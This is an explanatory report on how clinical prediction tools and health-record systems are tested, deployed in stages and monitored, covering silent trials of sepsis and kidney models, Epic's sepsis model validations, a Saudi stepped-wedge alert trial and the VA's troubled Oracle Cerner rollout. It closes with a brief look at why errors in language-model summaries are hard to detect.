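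The last step is to judge whether 29 correct warnings a day are worth the time spent on 220 wrong ones, and whether nurses would still take the warnings seriously after a month. The numbers alone can't settle this, but the silent trial did suggest where to start. The model was best at predicting sepsis within the next eight hours in the emergency department (AUROC 0.90) and worst in intensive care (0.76), where nearly everyone is very ill and patients are harder to tell apart by score.

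### A model that flagged every kidney

Silent trials can also catch technical faults. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model from Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children that reads ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys and predicts which will need surgery. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 on images held back from the original data to 0.50 in a silent trial in 2020. The model flagged all 523 kidneys at the threshold the team had chosen.

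The team first suspected a change in the patients, because the new infants were younger and more of them had a blockage on the right side. Adjusting the model for age and side hardly helped. The main cause was a change in file format, from JPEG for the original images to PNG for the new ones. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUROC to 0.84. After retraining, the model scored 0.92 in a second silent trial.

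Testing on more of the old images wouldn't have found this fault, because they were all in a format the model could already handle. If the clinic had gone live straight away, every family would have received a warning. Because the trial was silent, the fault delayed the team by some months but didn't harm the infants.

### Two versions of one sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which checked the model's scores against the records of 38,455 hospital stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63. It would have raised an alert for 18% of hospitalized patients and missed 67% of those with sepsis. It identified 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly,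 but these were only 7% of sepsis cases.

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, much of the gap between Epic's figures and the Michigan team's came from how each defined success. Epic had built the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it. The Michigan team used definitions closer to Medicare's and the CDC's, and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. When the model raised an alert, the patient had a 12% chance of having sepsis at some point in the rest of the stay.

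A later study suggests that the model's predictions partly reflected what doctors already suspected. If a doctor orders a blood culture because a patient looks septic, a model that uses the order can predict sepsis without giving the doctor any new information. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the researchers suspected the model's data contained such clues. Dutta and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.62 for all predictions and 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, for only those made before treatment began. A silent trial that doesn't account for timing can therefore give a good result for a model that is useless as a warning.

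Epic's second version, released in 2022, learns from each hospital's own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared it with the first version in 227,091 visits at four health systems. The new version was better everywhere. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, its PPV was between 13% and 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis. The four systems nonetheless had quite different results:

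| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before clinicians suspected sepsis | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have missed many of the patients it caught with 14. Another problem, which the AUROC doesn't show, was that 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients met the definition of sepsis before they had a usable score. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available.

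These figures also make the alerts look more useful than a nurse would find them. A patient counts as a success if the score crosses the threshold at any time before sepsis begins, even days before. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* examines the difference between judging a model by patient and by prediction. When Wong and colleagues checked whether sepsis followed a high score within 12 hours, it did for only one high score in 21 to 35. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of those remaining would still be false.

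According to Epic, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025. More than 100 organizations were still using the first.

### What silent trials usually measure

Researchers have no standard method for running a silent trial and no standard name for one. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, list "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as other names. Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues screened 891 articles for *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* and found 75 that described a silent trial. Nearly all of the 75 reported technical measures such as AUROC and PPV. Far fewer checked the model's output against what clinicians at the site had found to be true, and some of those checks were much more thorough than others. The reviewers found relatively little about how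 people would use the model or whether the hospital had consulted those people.

In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Tikhomirov says some trials used measures with no clinical value. Her co-author Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write guidance, would like silent trials to be mandatory. That seems reasonable for a model like Epic's first model, whose weaknesses would have appeared within months. But a mandatory trial that reported only an AUROC would leave out much of what a hospital needs to know.

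Some of the missing information is easy to collect. Kwong and colleagues sent families a questionnaire about the use of AI in their care. They also found that getting a prediction from the software took less than a minute. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running silent trials in pathology, lists failed runs and missing data among the things to track. A hospital could also wait until the patients had gone home, then show nurses a sample of the stored alerts and ask what they would have done.

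A silent trial can't show whether clinicians will believe an alert, how quickly they will act, whether they will order needless antibiotics, or whether they will stop looking for sepsis in patients without an alert. Asking them beforehand would not reliably show what they would do at three in the morning with six patients. The kidney alerts that Wilson and colleagues tested identified a real change in patients' blood and still did not improve outcomes.

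A model can also do better in practice than its accuracy suggests. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) mentions a small, single-center randomized trial of the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Patients whose clinicians received the alerts spent more days alive and out of hospital over the following four weeks. A poor model may still help if it makes busy staff recheck the right patients a little sooner. One small trial is weak evidence for that, but it is a reason not to judge a model by its AUROC alone.

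### When an alert changes what it predicts

Once clinicians can see the alerts, accuracy itself becomes hard to measure. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 30 of the 100 would become seriously ill without extra treatment. Among the other 900, 10 become ill. Then the hospital turns on the alerts, and early treatment protects half of the 30:

| | Silent | Live |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged patients who become ill | 30 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
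| Unflagged patients who become ill | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| Apparent PPV | 30% | 15% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 75% | 60% |

The model is as good as before and has spared 15 people a serious illness, but its PPV seems to have halved. Under a rule requiring a PPV of 20%, a hospital would approve the model while its output was hidden from clinicians, then shut it off once it started to help patients.

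*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) shows the same effect in simulations and proposes a correction. In the example, this means adding the 15 prevented illnesses back to the 15 that occurred, which restores the PPV to 30%. Nobody can observe prevented illnesses, so the method estimates them from how many more patients received treatment after go-live and how well the treatment works. It recovered the true figures in simulations, but it assumes that the hospital has measured everything that influences both treatment and outcome. It also works only for models that make one prediction per patient or visit, unlike Epic's sepsis model, which makes one every 15 minutes.

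Sepsis alerts can also create a bias in the other direction. A patient meets the Sepsis-3 definition only if someone orders a culture and gives antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both for a patient whose organs are failing for a reason other than infection, the patient will be recorded as having sepsis and the alert will look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, because the second version's alerts were live during the study. They found no change in the recorded rate of sepsis, which is somewhat reassuring, but the rate would also have stayed level if prevented cases and falsely labeled ones canceled out. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

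The direct solution is to keep withholding alerts for a random sample of patients. Ansari and colleagues point out that this raises an ethical problem, because once clinicians rely on a tool, patients without it may get worse care. That objection is strong when there is good evidence that the tool helps. Before then, making it means assuming the benefit that the random sample is meant to test. The ethics boards in the kidney-alert trial let the hospitals withhold alerts for half of the patients, and in two of the six hospitals those patients did better.

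### Deployments with better results

Several hospitals have reported more success with their own sepsis models than Michigan found with Epic's first version. Duke University Hospital ran a six-month pilot of Sepsis Watch, which checks emergency department patients every five minutes. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that the system was running more than 99% of the time and identified about seven high-risk patients a day. The review also reports improved care, but its figures for prompt antibiotics and blood cultures are from before the launch. The evidence for accuracy is better. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested the model on 205,005 emergency department visits at another health system, Summa Health, and found an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.96. The model was therefore accurate outside Duke, but that doesn't show whether it helped patients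 at either place.

Johns Hopkins researchers studied patient outcomes with their own system, TREWS, at five hospitals. As Boussina and colleagues summarize it, deaths, organ failure and length of stay all fell when a clinician confirmed the alert. The study compared patients whose clinicians confirmed the alert promptly with patients whose clinicians did not. A doctor on an overstretched ward may be slow to answer the alert and also slow with everything else, so better staffing may explain some of the benefit. The researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, but it is difficult to tell from a record how rushed a doctor was.

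The COMPOSER model at the University of California San Diego sends its alerts to nurses, who decide whether to call a doctor. When a patient's data look unlike anything in its training data, the model labels the case indeterminate, which reduces false alarms. In two emergency departments, each nurse saw fewer than two alerts a month. Nurses closed 5.9% of the alerts without responding, and more than half the time they said they would notify a doctor at once.

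Boussina and colleagues estimate that COMPOSER prevented 22 deaths in five months. Among patients with sepsis, 9.5% died in hospital after the model went live, compared with an expected 11.4% (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 13.0%). But the expected figure is a statistical forecast. The actual death rate before go-live was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the forecast being right that the rate would otherwise have risen. Recorded sepsis cases also rose, from 7.2 to 7.9 a day by my calculation from the published counts. If some of the additional cases were mild, the death rate would fall even if the model saved no one. Patients' measured severity was about the same in both periods, which counts against that explanation. Deaths fell significantly at one of the two hospitals and did not change significantly at the other.

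*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a language model that the San Diego team has since added to COMPOSER. When COMPOSER's score falls in an uncertain range, the language model evaluates 19 possible diagnoses, including conditions that resemble sepsis.

Kaiser Permanente's program in Northern California had a stronger comparison. Its model predicts deterioration of any kind, not only sepsis. Nurses at a remote center review the record of each flagged patient and call the hospital's rapid response team if they agree there is a problem, so ward staff don't see the false alarms the nurses filter out. Kaiser introduced the program at 19 hospitals one after another between 2016 and 2019, and the hospitals still waiting recorded which patients would have triggered an alert. In results published in 2020, flagged patients were less likely to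 die within 30 days at hospitals with the program than at hospitals without it (adjusted relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90).

The same model flagged the patients in both groups of that comparison, which removes the problem of mild cases. But Kaiser didn't choose the order of the hospitals at random. If the best-prepared hospitals went first, they might have had fewer deaths anyway.

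### Letting chance decide who goes first

In a stepped-wedge trial, the design Bakker and colleagues used in Dutch intensive care, sites start using a tool in random order. Managers give up only the choice of which site starts when. In return, they can compare sites that have started with sites that haven't in the same month, when the season, a staffing crisis or an epidemic is affecting all of them.

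*Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* (Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial of sepsis alerts in 45 wards across five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. For the first two months, the alert was silent everywhere. Then, every two months, five randomly chosen wards switched to visible alerts, until all 45 had them. The silent phase therefore lasted two months for the first group and 18 months for the last. The research team and the wards learned which wards were next only a month ahead, which left time for training but little opportunity to rearrange the order.

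On the silent wards, the software logged every alert it would have shown, so the researchers could compare flagged patients in both groups, as Kaiser did.

The trial also shows why the analysis has to account for changes over time. It began in October 2019, a few months before COVID arrived. Some wards had to leave the trial while they served as intensive care units, and others took only COVID patients. In a stepped-wedge trial, more wards have the software as time passes, so anything bad that happens late mostly affects wards with the software and can make the software look worse than it is. The Saudi team therefore compared wards within the same period and adjusted for whether each was a COVID ward.

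In results published in 2024, covering about 60,000 patients, the adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with visible alerts (relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93). There were also harms, as more patients caught *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics, and more started dialysis. The researchers had planned from the outset to look for the infection.

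The Saudi trial is better evidence that a sepsis alert saves lives than any of the machine-learning studies above, yet its alert used no machine learning. It fired on qSOFA, a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and confusion. Ward staff also received training, and managers could see on a dashboard how quickly nurses and doctors responded to each alert, with targets of 15 and 30 minutes. The trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the alert alone. We also don't know how much accuracy matters, because nobody has run the same trial with a better model. But a hospital that buys a better model and leaves out the training and dashboards has no reason to expect the same result.

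The trial had one important weakness as a model for staged deployment. Its plan contained no interim analysis, so each group of wards would switch to using alerts on its scheduled date, whatever had happened in the earlier groups. Requiring a check on deaths before each new group switched would have been difficult at first. Each ward was expected to have about 145 patients per period, so the first five wards would have had about 725 patients and 23 deaths in their first two months with alerts, too few to detect anything but a very large increase in deaths. Early checks would have had to rely on treatment times, with deaths considered later, when more wards had switched.

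### After the last ward has switched

By the end of a stepped-wedge trial, clinicians on every ward can see the model's output, so the hospital no longer has a comparison group. The model can still drift, but there is little evidence about how often this happens. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a systematic review, found that most studies of sepsis models in live use didn't report how accurate the models were there. In the three that did, accuracy had improved in one and fallen markedly in two. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) looked for studies of any clinical AI after development and included only 18, few of which monitored a model in live use.

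A model that performs poorly at a hospital may have been inaccurate from the start, rather than getting worse over time (drift). *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found that Epic's first sepsis model identified about a third of sepsis cases. The study covered less than a year and did not show a decline, so the model may have been just as poor on its first day. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless presents it as a clear example of decline over time, and says it identified only 7% of cases. That 7% includes only the patients the model caught whom clinicians had not treated promptly. The distinction between drift and poor initial accuracy matters because retraining may correct drift, while a model that never worked at a site should not have passed the first gate.

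Fosset and colleagues are more convincing on what to monitor. They distinguish a model's accuracy from its benefit to patients, because either can change without the other. For example, a sepsis model may remain accurate after nurses stop acting on its alerts. They also warn against careless retraining. If early treatment saves most of the patients a model flags, a new version trained on the resulting records may rate similar patients as low risk and stop flagging them.

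Waiting for outcomes delays any warning of drift. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests tracking an earlier outcome as a stand-in, such as survival at 5 days for a model that predicts survival at 30 days. It also recommends control charts, which factories use to tell a real change in a process from ordinary variation. Hospitals can chart alert counts and missing inputs from the first day, because neither depends on knowing who became ill.

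When the vendor offers an update, a hospital will want to know if it can skip another trial. *Just Trial Once* (2025) argues that higher average accuracy isn't enough to justify the switch, because the new version may be less accurate for an important group of patients. An update is a good time for a second silent trial, in which the new version runs alongside the old one but clinicians don't see its output.

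Simple rules can also fail, even when patients and practice stay the same. In 2016 Adam Wright and colleagues described several malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One alert was meant to remind doctors to check the thyroid function of patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the gland. In 2009 the hospital changed its internal code for the drug but didn't update the rule. The alert still fired for patients whose records had the old code, so alerts declined gradually instead of stopping at once. Nobody noticed for more than three years. In another case, an accidental edit disabled a reminder to test young children for lead. The team also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, and 27 had seen at least one malfunction at their own hospital.

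Clinicians complain about alerts that appear too often but rarely notice when one stops appearing. Comparing the number of alerts with the number of patients taking amiodarone would have exposed the fault in the amiodarone rule much sooner. The total number of alerts alone would have helped little, because a slow fall could have meant that doctors were prescribing the drug less. Staff would also have found the fault much sooner if they had tested the rule after every change to the software or the drug codes, using a fictitious patient in the hospital's test system with amiodarone on the medication list and no recent thyroid test.

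## How did the US veterans' health system decide when to pause and restart its rollout?

In October 2020 the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) switched its hospital in Spokane, Washington, to a new EHR. Within days, some orders for scans and appointments were not reaching their intended recipients, and the doctors who had entered them saw no sign of the problem.

Spokane was the first site in a plan to replace the record system of the whole veterans' health service, which serves more than 9 million people. VA's own software, VistA, was decades old, and three attempts to replace it had failed. In 2017 VA chose the commercial system that the Defense Department was already installing in military hospitals, so that people could keep one record when they moved from military service to veterans' care. The vendor, Cerner, had also supplied the order-entry software in Pittsburgh and at Stanford.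 Oracle bought Cerner in 2022.

Each site had to switch over all at once, so the stages of this rollout were groups of sites, and the gates were the decisions to move on to the next group. The early dates come from *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, Harris's (2026) testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. The dates of the first three waves of 2026 come from *Beyond Go-Live*, Orto's statement for the Veterans of Foreign Wars.

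| Go-live | Sites | Total live |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2020 | Spokane, Washington | 1 |
| March to June 2022 | Walla Walla, Washington; Columbus, Ohio; Roseburg and White City, Oregon | 5 |
| March 2024 | North Chicago, Illinois | 6 |
| April 2026 | Four in Michigan | 10 |
| June 2026 | Three in Ohio, one in Kentucky | 14 |
| August 2026 | Three in Indiana | 17 |
| By November 2026 | Cleveland and Alaska | 19 |
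| 2027 (planned) | 26 more | 45 |

### Orders that went nowhere

*The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022), a report by the VA's inspector general, describes how the new software failed to deliver some doctors' orders in Spokane. To order a scan or a follow-up visit, a doctor had to pick a location from a menu. The software could deliver the order only if Cerner had matched that kind of order to that location, but the menu listed every location. When a doctor picked an unmatched one, the software accepted the signature, showed the order as complete and moved it to a list called the unknown queue. Hospital staff couldn't see the list, so a Cerner employee had to send it to them every day so they could cancel and re-enter each order by hand. VistA, the older system, would have warned the doctor and refused the signature.

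The first sign of lost orders came from patients who asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. On October 28, four days after the system went live, a radiology technician reported the problem. The next day, Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 lost orders. By June 2021 the total had passed 11,000, with 8,531 for radiology and 2,512 for other services.

VA clinicians made 1,286 assessments of possible harm and identified 149 adverse events: 2 major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. In one major case, a clinician ordered psychiatric follow-up for a homeless patient at risk of suicide, but nobody scheduled the visit. The patient later called a crisis line with a razor in hand and was hospitalized. Events counted as minor if the patient had no injury and needed no extra care, so they include some long delays. One patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for an appointment.

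VA's deputy secretary disputed the report, arguing that orders usually went unfilled because of human error and that the radiology orders did not belong in the count. The human error argument is weak, since the software offered doctors a wrong choice and then confirmed it. Excluding the radiology orders would still leave 2,512 lost orders, and it would affect the harm findings less, because the 149 adverse events come from reviews of individual cases. The inspector general did not check VA's data independently, but the people who classified the harm worked for VA's health service and had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

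Cerner's customers had been discussing problems with the queue on a help forum since at least 2014, but the inspector general found no evidence that the company gave VA any usable information about the queue before go-live. Cerner later produced a document stating that a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020, but that leader told the inspector general they had known nothing about it. Testers would probably have found the fault if they had sent a dummy order of each kind to every location on the menu and checked whether it arrived. Testing whether doctors could sign orders would not have revealed the fault.

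### Going live again in 2022

VA reviewed the program in 2021 and paused launches at new sites to address the problems in Spokane. In February of that year, GAO had recommended that VA wait until it had closed every critical test finding and had closed or formally deferred every high-severity one. This was the closest the early rollout came to a gate with a stated criterion. The next four sites met it, going live with no critical or high-severity findings, according to GAO's *Electronic Health Records* (2025).

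By then VA also had evidence of harm. A safety team sent to Spokane had found 60 safety concerns and ranked the unknown queue among the three worst. In November 2021, staff prepared a briefing for the deputy secretary covering all kinds of safety events linked to the new record, not only lost orders. They had finished 1,225 reviews and found 2 major, 21 moderate and 185 mild harms, and more than 2,000 reports were still awaiting review. The deputy secretary did not mention harm when testifying to Congress that month. In April 2022, a month after Walla Walla went live, the head of the program told Congress they did not believe there was any evidence that the system had harmed patients.

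VA lacked evidence that its repairs had worked. Cerner removed the unmatched locations from the menu in September 2021 and added a warning for doctors in February 2022. VA staff could not view the queue themselves until March, the month the system went live in Walla Walla. Orders kept arriving, and VA OIG found 206 in the queue in May. On June 23 the head of the program said the average was 28, but VA OIG staff had counted 522 that morning. VA could have counted the orders in Spokane's queue for a few weeks after the February repair, before four more sites came to depend on it.

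Users at the initial sites reported patient safety problems and unreliable software, and after the June go-lives VA delayed the next ones. All four new sites had met the test criterion, yet VA had to stop within months. The criterion could catch only the problems that the tests were able to find. The unknown queue would have passed a test against the design, because the software was doing what its designers intended.

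The inspector general had also recommended that VA review how Cerner had left VA uninformed. The status page for VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue* lists that recommendation as closed in September 2022 and not implemented. VA carried out the other recommendation, to evaluate the queue and the repairs, by February 2023.

### The halt of April 2023

In March 2023, a VA team reviewing what had to be fixed before the system went live at more sites listed 14 high-priority improvements for patient safety. Although the program had already cost billions of dollars, VA halted the rollout the next month because veterans and clinicians were still reporting that the system fell short of expectations. In a 2022 survey, only 7% of users had viewed it favorably.

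But VA did not say how good the system would have to become before the rollout could resume. It called the pause a "reset" and made its first goal getting the system to work as promised at the first five sites, but it gave no figure for measuring that. Mike Bost, who chaired the House committee on veterans' affairs, had suggested a local test. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Lawmaker says VA must have increased oversight on Oracle Cerner EHR rollout*, he says the most important standard is that the person in charge of the facility is comfortable going ahead. A local veto is useful against a schedule set in Washington, but it can't protect against faults that nobody at the facility knows about, so Spokane's managers could have been entirely comfortable going ahead in October 2020.

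VA eventually chose nine measures of progress, including users' experience of the system. By March 2025 it had set baselines and targets for eight of them. In September 2025 it added those for the ninth, the time taken to resolve requests for changes. VA found that this time was stable at 80 days or less and made that the target. A target set at the current level can reveal that a service is getting worse, but it doesn't require improvement.

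The halt protected patients at hospitals still waiting for the software. It did much less for the five sites that already had it, because none went back to VistA. Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health EHR turns VA medical centers upside down* quotes Matt Rosendale, then chair of the subcommittee overseeing the program, as saying that the five sites had needed at least 20% more pharmacy staff to process roughly the same number of prescriptions.

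### The exception at North Chicago

VA made one exception to the pause, for the Lovell Federal Health Care Center in North Chicago, which went live in March 2024. Lovell is the only fully integrated hospital system that VA and the Defense Department run together. Its staff treat both departments' patients, so it has more to gain from a shared record than any other site.

The first five sites still had problems. Fierce Healthcare's *Lawmakers grill VA, Oracle leaders over pharmacy-related patient safety issues* describes a draft inspector general finding that a coding error had spread incorrect identification numbers from hospitals and clinics on the new system. Lawmakers discussed the finding shortly before North Chicago switched over.

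VA and Oracle later cited North Chicago as a success, and it too had no severe test findings at go-live. But North Chicago is weak evidence for how the rest of the rollout will go, because no other site has its joint staff and funding. Users there, like those at the first five sites, said the vendor's training had not prepared them for their specific jobs.

### Deciding to restart

Healthcare Dive reported that VA planned to resume the rollout by the end of the 2025 fiscal year. In December 2024, VA announced that it had begun planning to deploy the system at four Michigan sites in mid-2026. Tanya Bradsher, then VA's deputy secretary, explained the decision in a statement reposted by WeSalute, saying that veterans' trust and the system's performance had improved "across the board".

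Most users were still unhappy. In September 2024, 1,247 of 1,670 users (75%) disagreed that the system made them as efficient as possible. Legis1 reports that 13% agreed, and that 58 of 71 users interviewed by GAO in 2023 and 2024 thought the system had increased risks to patients. GAO had deliberately included heads of departments among the 71, so the result shows that the concern was widespread among people who knew the work, but not how common it was among users overall. VA had made more than 1,500 changes to the system by June 2024, but about 1,800 requests were still waiting in February 2025.

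In March 2025, more than a year before the Michigan go-lives, VA added nine more sites to the plan for 2026, so results from Michigan could not have influenced that decision. Bad results there could still interrupt the schedule, but somebody would have to make the case for stopping. With a proper gate, the rollout would pause by default until the results justified continuing.

*Ready, Set, Go-Live* (2026), the record of a House Committee on Veterans' Affairs hearing on December 15, 2025, shows how little VA and its vendor, Oracle, had planned for failure at the first sites. The four Michigan go-lives were 117 days away. Representative Morgan Luttrell of Texas asked Oracle's Seema Verma whether the other sites would go ahead if those four failed. Verma replied that Oracle would discuss it with VA, then acknowledged, "We have not had that discussion."

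The same month, a letter published by Senator Murray's office (2025) warned that VA had not adequately addressed known defects before adopting the faster timetable.

### An independent assessment that never took place

Harris (2025), in *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, told the same hearing that VA had no plans for an independent operational assessment, in which outsiders check whether the system suits its users in real work. GAO had recommended one in May 2023, and VA had agreed. By November 2024, VA officials were saying that the project had no approved funding and that VA already used other independent checks, such as end-user testing.

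Verma argued that an outside assessor would add cost and find nothing new, because VA and Oracle had tested and installed many updates at the six live sites. Those updates are some evidence that the testing worked, but they went to staff who already knew the system, unlike the staff in Michigan. Oracle was also judging its own product, and the company's predecessor had known about the unknown queue for years without seeing a need to tell VA.

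### VA's case for going faster

At the hearing, Neil Evans, the program's acting head, gave VA's reasons for taking four hospitals live together. All VA sites on the new record share one copy of the software, and VA had settled on a national baseline of more than 1,000 standard workflows. The more alike the hospitals are, the more VA can learn about the others by testing at one.

Neighboring hospitals also share patients. More than 20% of the patients seen in Ann Arbor have a primary care doctor elsewhere in Michigan, so switching the state's hospitals one at a time would have temporarily split those patients' records between two systems. Avoiding such splits is the usual argument for switching every hospital at once, and it is a good argument for switching the hospitals in this region together.

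Preparation had improved too. More than 400 staff in Michigan had trained as "super users", who help their colleagues, and the practice sessions covered 98 scenarios, up from 13 at North Chicago. At the live sites, the software had met its contractual standard of more than 95% incident-free time for 21 months. Favorable answers in the user survey had risen from 7% to 33%. Only about a fifth of users reply to the survey, and some of the rise may come from staff getting used to the system's faults, but a change that large probably reflects real improvement.

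Tom Barrett, the Michigan congressman who chaired the hearing, was not persuaded. He pointed out that 34 complex new workflows would be used for the first time in Michigan, at four hospitals at once. Harris worried about support because Cerner had been slow to resolve trouble reports at the first sites, even though those sites went live one or two at a time.

VA restarted the rollout in Michigan on April 11, 2026. In Nextgov's *EHR restart was ‘phenomenal’ despite persistent challenges at initial sites* (2026), VA Secretary Doug Collins says the restart went "flawlessly" but that VA still has to fix problems at the first sites. By September, Harris had confirmed that VA was going live at several sites without critical or high-severity issues, and GAO closed its two recommendations from 2021. The Veterans of Foreign Wars, which had criticized the earlier go-lives, praised the preparation and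 the outreach to veterans.

GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, published in November 2026, reports that VA had reached all 13 sites in six months, whereas the first six had taken three and a half years. After the Michigan hospitals went live, VA officials said they were generally meeting their performance targets, which the officials took to mean that the hospitals could generally serve veterans as they had before.

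These results are much better than Spokane's and support VA's approach. But VA reported them itself, they cover four of the 13 new sites, and measures of overall performance are better at detecting a slowdown across a hospital than failures in the care of a few dozen patients. In Spokane, VA began reviewing individual cases for harm eight months after the system went live. The Ohio and Kentucky sites switched over about two months after Michigan, too soon for a delay like the diabetes patient's to be discovered.

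Starting with four hospitals gave VA a chance to learn more than it had from Spokane alone, since the kidney-alert trial suggests that one site can be a poor guide to the next. But VA would have needed enough time between waves to study the results and use what it learned.

### The case for another pause

In autumn 2026, an association of VA physicians and dentists asked Congress to pause the rollout. Before VA goes further, the association wants independent reviews of patient safety and problems fixed at the hospitals already using the system (Graham, 2026, *VA physicians' and dentists' association urges pause*).

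GAO has not called for a pause, but its findings support part of the association's case. VA had yet to fully implement 16 of the 18 recommendations GAO had made since 2020 as of December 2025, 14 as of August 2026 and 11 as of November 2026. These totals somewhat understate VA's progress. Evans told Congress that VA had made significant progress on eight recommendations and that GAO wanted to see results from Michigan before closing them. Harris agreed that this was true of some, but not of most of the 12 that GAO considers priorities.

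Three of the recommendations matter more than the total, because they ask VA to do something before it goes live anywhere else:

| Condition for further go-lives | Status in August 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Set targets for user satisfaction and show progress toward them | Partially implemented |
| Improve staff's scores for readiness to change | Not implemented |
| Set and use measures for the quality of data moved from the old system | Not implemented |

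VA had agreed with all three, but by the end of that month it had gone live at 11 more sites. It had fully met only one of the conditions GAO had proposed, the one about test findings, which the troubled sites of 2022 had also met.

The plan for 26 sites in 2027 has the same weakness. In November 2026, VA had not finished surveying user satisfaction after the new sites went live, and it still had no independent operational assessment. *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a former Oracle employee's allegation that the company laid her off for warning that poor training and unresolved clinical problems could endanger veterans. An independent review could check her allegation, which doesn't by itself establish that the new sites are unsafe.

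Michael Baumgartner, who represents eastern Washington in Congress, told the Washington Examiner that the hospitals there had served as "guinea pigs" and that the trouble seemed to be continuing, but he did not ask for another pause (*Oracle layoffs raise new concerns for VA's electronic medical records rollout*).

A pause would require neighboring hospitals to work with two record systems for longer and VA to maintain VistA for longer. Staff who had trained for a go-live would also forget some of what they had learned. No published evidence shows that the 2026 sites have had anything like Spokane's problems. The association's request for independent reviews is therefore easier to defend than its request to stop the whole rollout. Reviewers could begin in Michigan while VA prepares the next hospitals, as long as VA waits for their findings before the first go-live of 2027.

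In August 2026, VA raised the ceiling on its Oracle contract from about $10 billion to about $27 billion. It now estimates that the rollout will cost $56.5 billion. *VA raised Oracle's contract cap to $27B* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that auditors were still waiting in November for the records behind that estimate. VA had also not produced a complete schedule of the work. Congress therefore can't easily compare the cost of a six-month delay with that of repairing faults at 26 more sites.

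Abandoning the system no longer seems to be an option. Collins told senators there was "no going back on the EHRM," the modernization program, according to FedScoop. He may be right, given how much VA has spent and how many hospitals now depend on the system. But without that option, VA can only advance or wait at each gate, and hospitals already using the system have to keep working with whatever faults remain.

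### The Defense Department's rollout

The Defense Department started installing the same product in 2017, at four facilities in Washington State. It also had trouble at its first sites, then continued in waves and completed its last deployment in March 2024. VA is now deploying in similar waves. The military rollout shows that a large health system can finish installing this product, which was reasonable to doubt in late 2022.

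It is weaker evidence of how safe the product is for veterans. They generally need more care than other people, and Verma told Congress that VA's pharmacies have "very specific and unique needs" that an off-the-shelf system did not meet. The two departments also use different configurations.

Even a careful study of the first military hospitals might not have prepared VA for Spokane. According to VA's inspector general, the unknown queue was inactive in the federal version of the software until May 2020, five months before Spokane went live. The inspector general could not tell what had happened to undeliverable orders before then, and passed the findings to the Defense Department's inspector general.

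## What changes when the AI writes text or acts on its own?

Doctors in Spokane could not see that an order had gone missing, because the screen showed it as complete. Errors in text from a language model can be just as hard to see. Suppose a doctor asks for a summary of a long patient record, and the summary is accurate but leaves out a serious bleed described in an old letter. No alert appears, so the doctor has nothing to accept or override. The doctor can find the omission only by reading the record, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

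A language model is also harder to test. A pharmacist can check a drug interaction rule with a few fictitious patients, because the rule has only a few possible results. A language model can take any note as input and produce almost any text in reply, so testers see only a small sample of what it may write. Its mistakes also tend to be plausible and written in good medical prose, so a tired reader can easily miss them.

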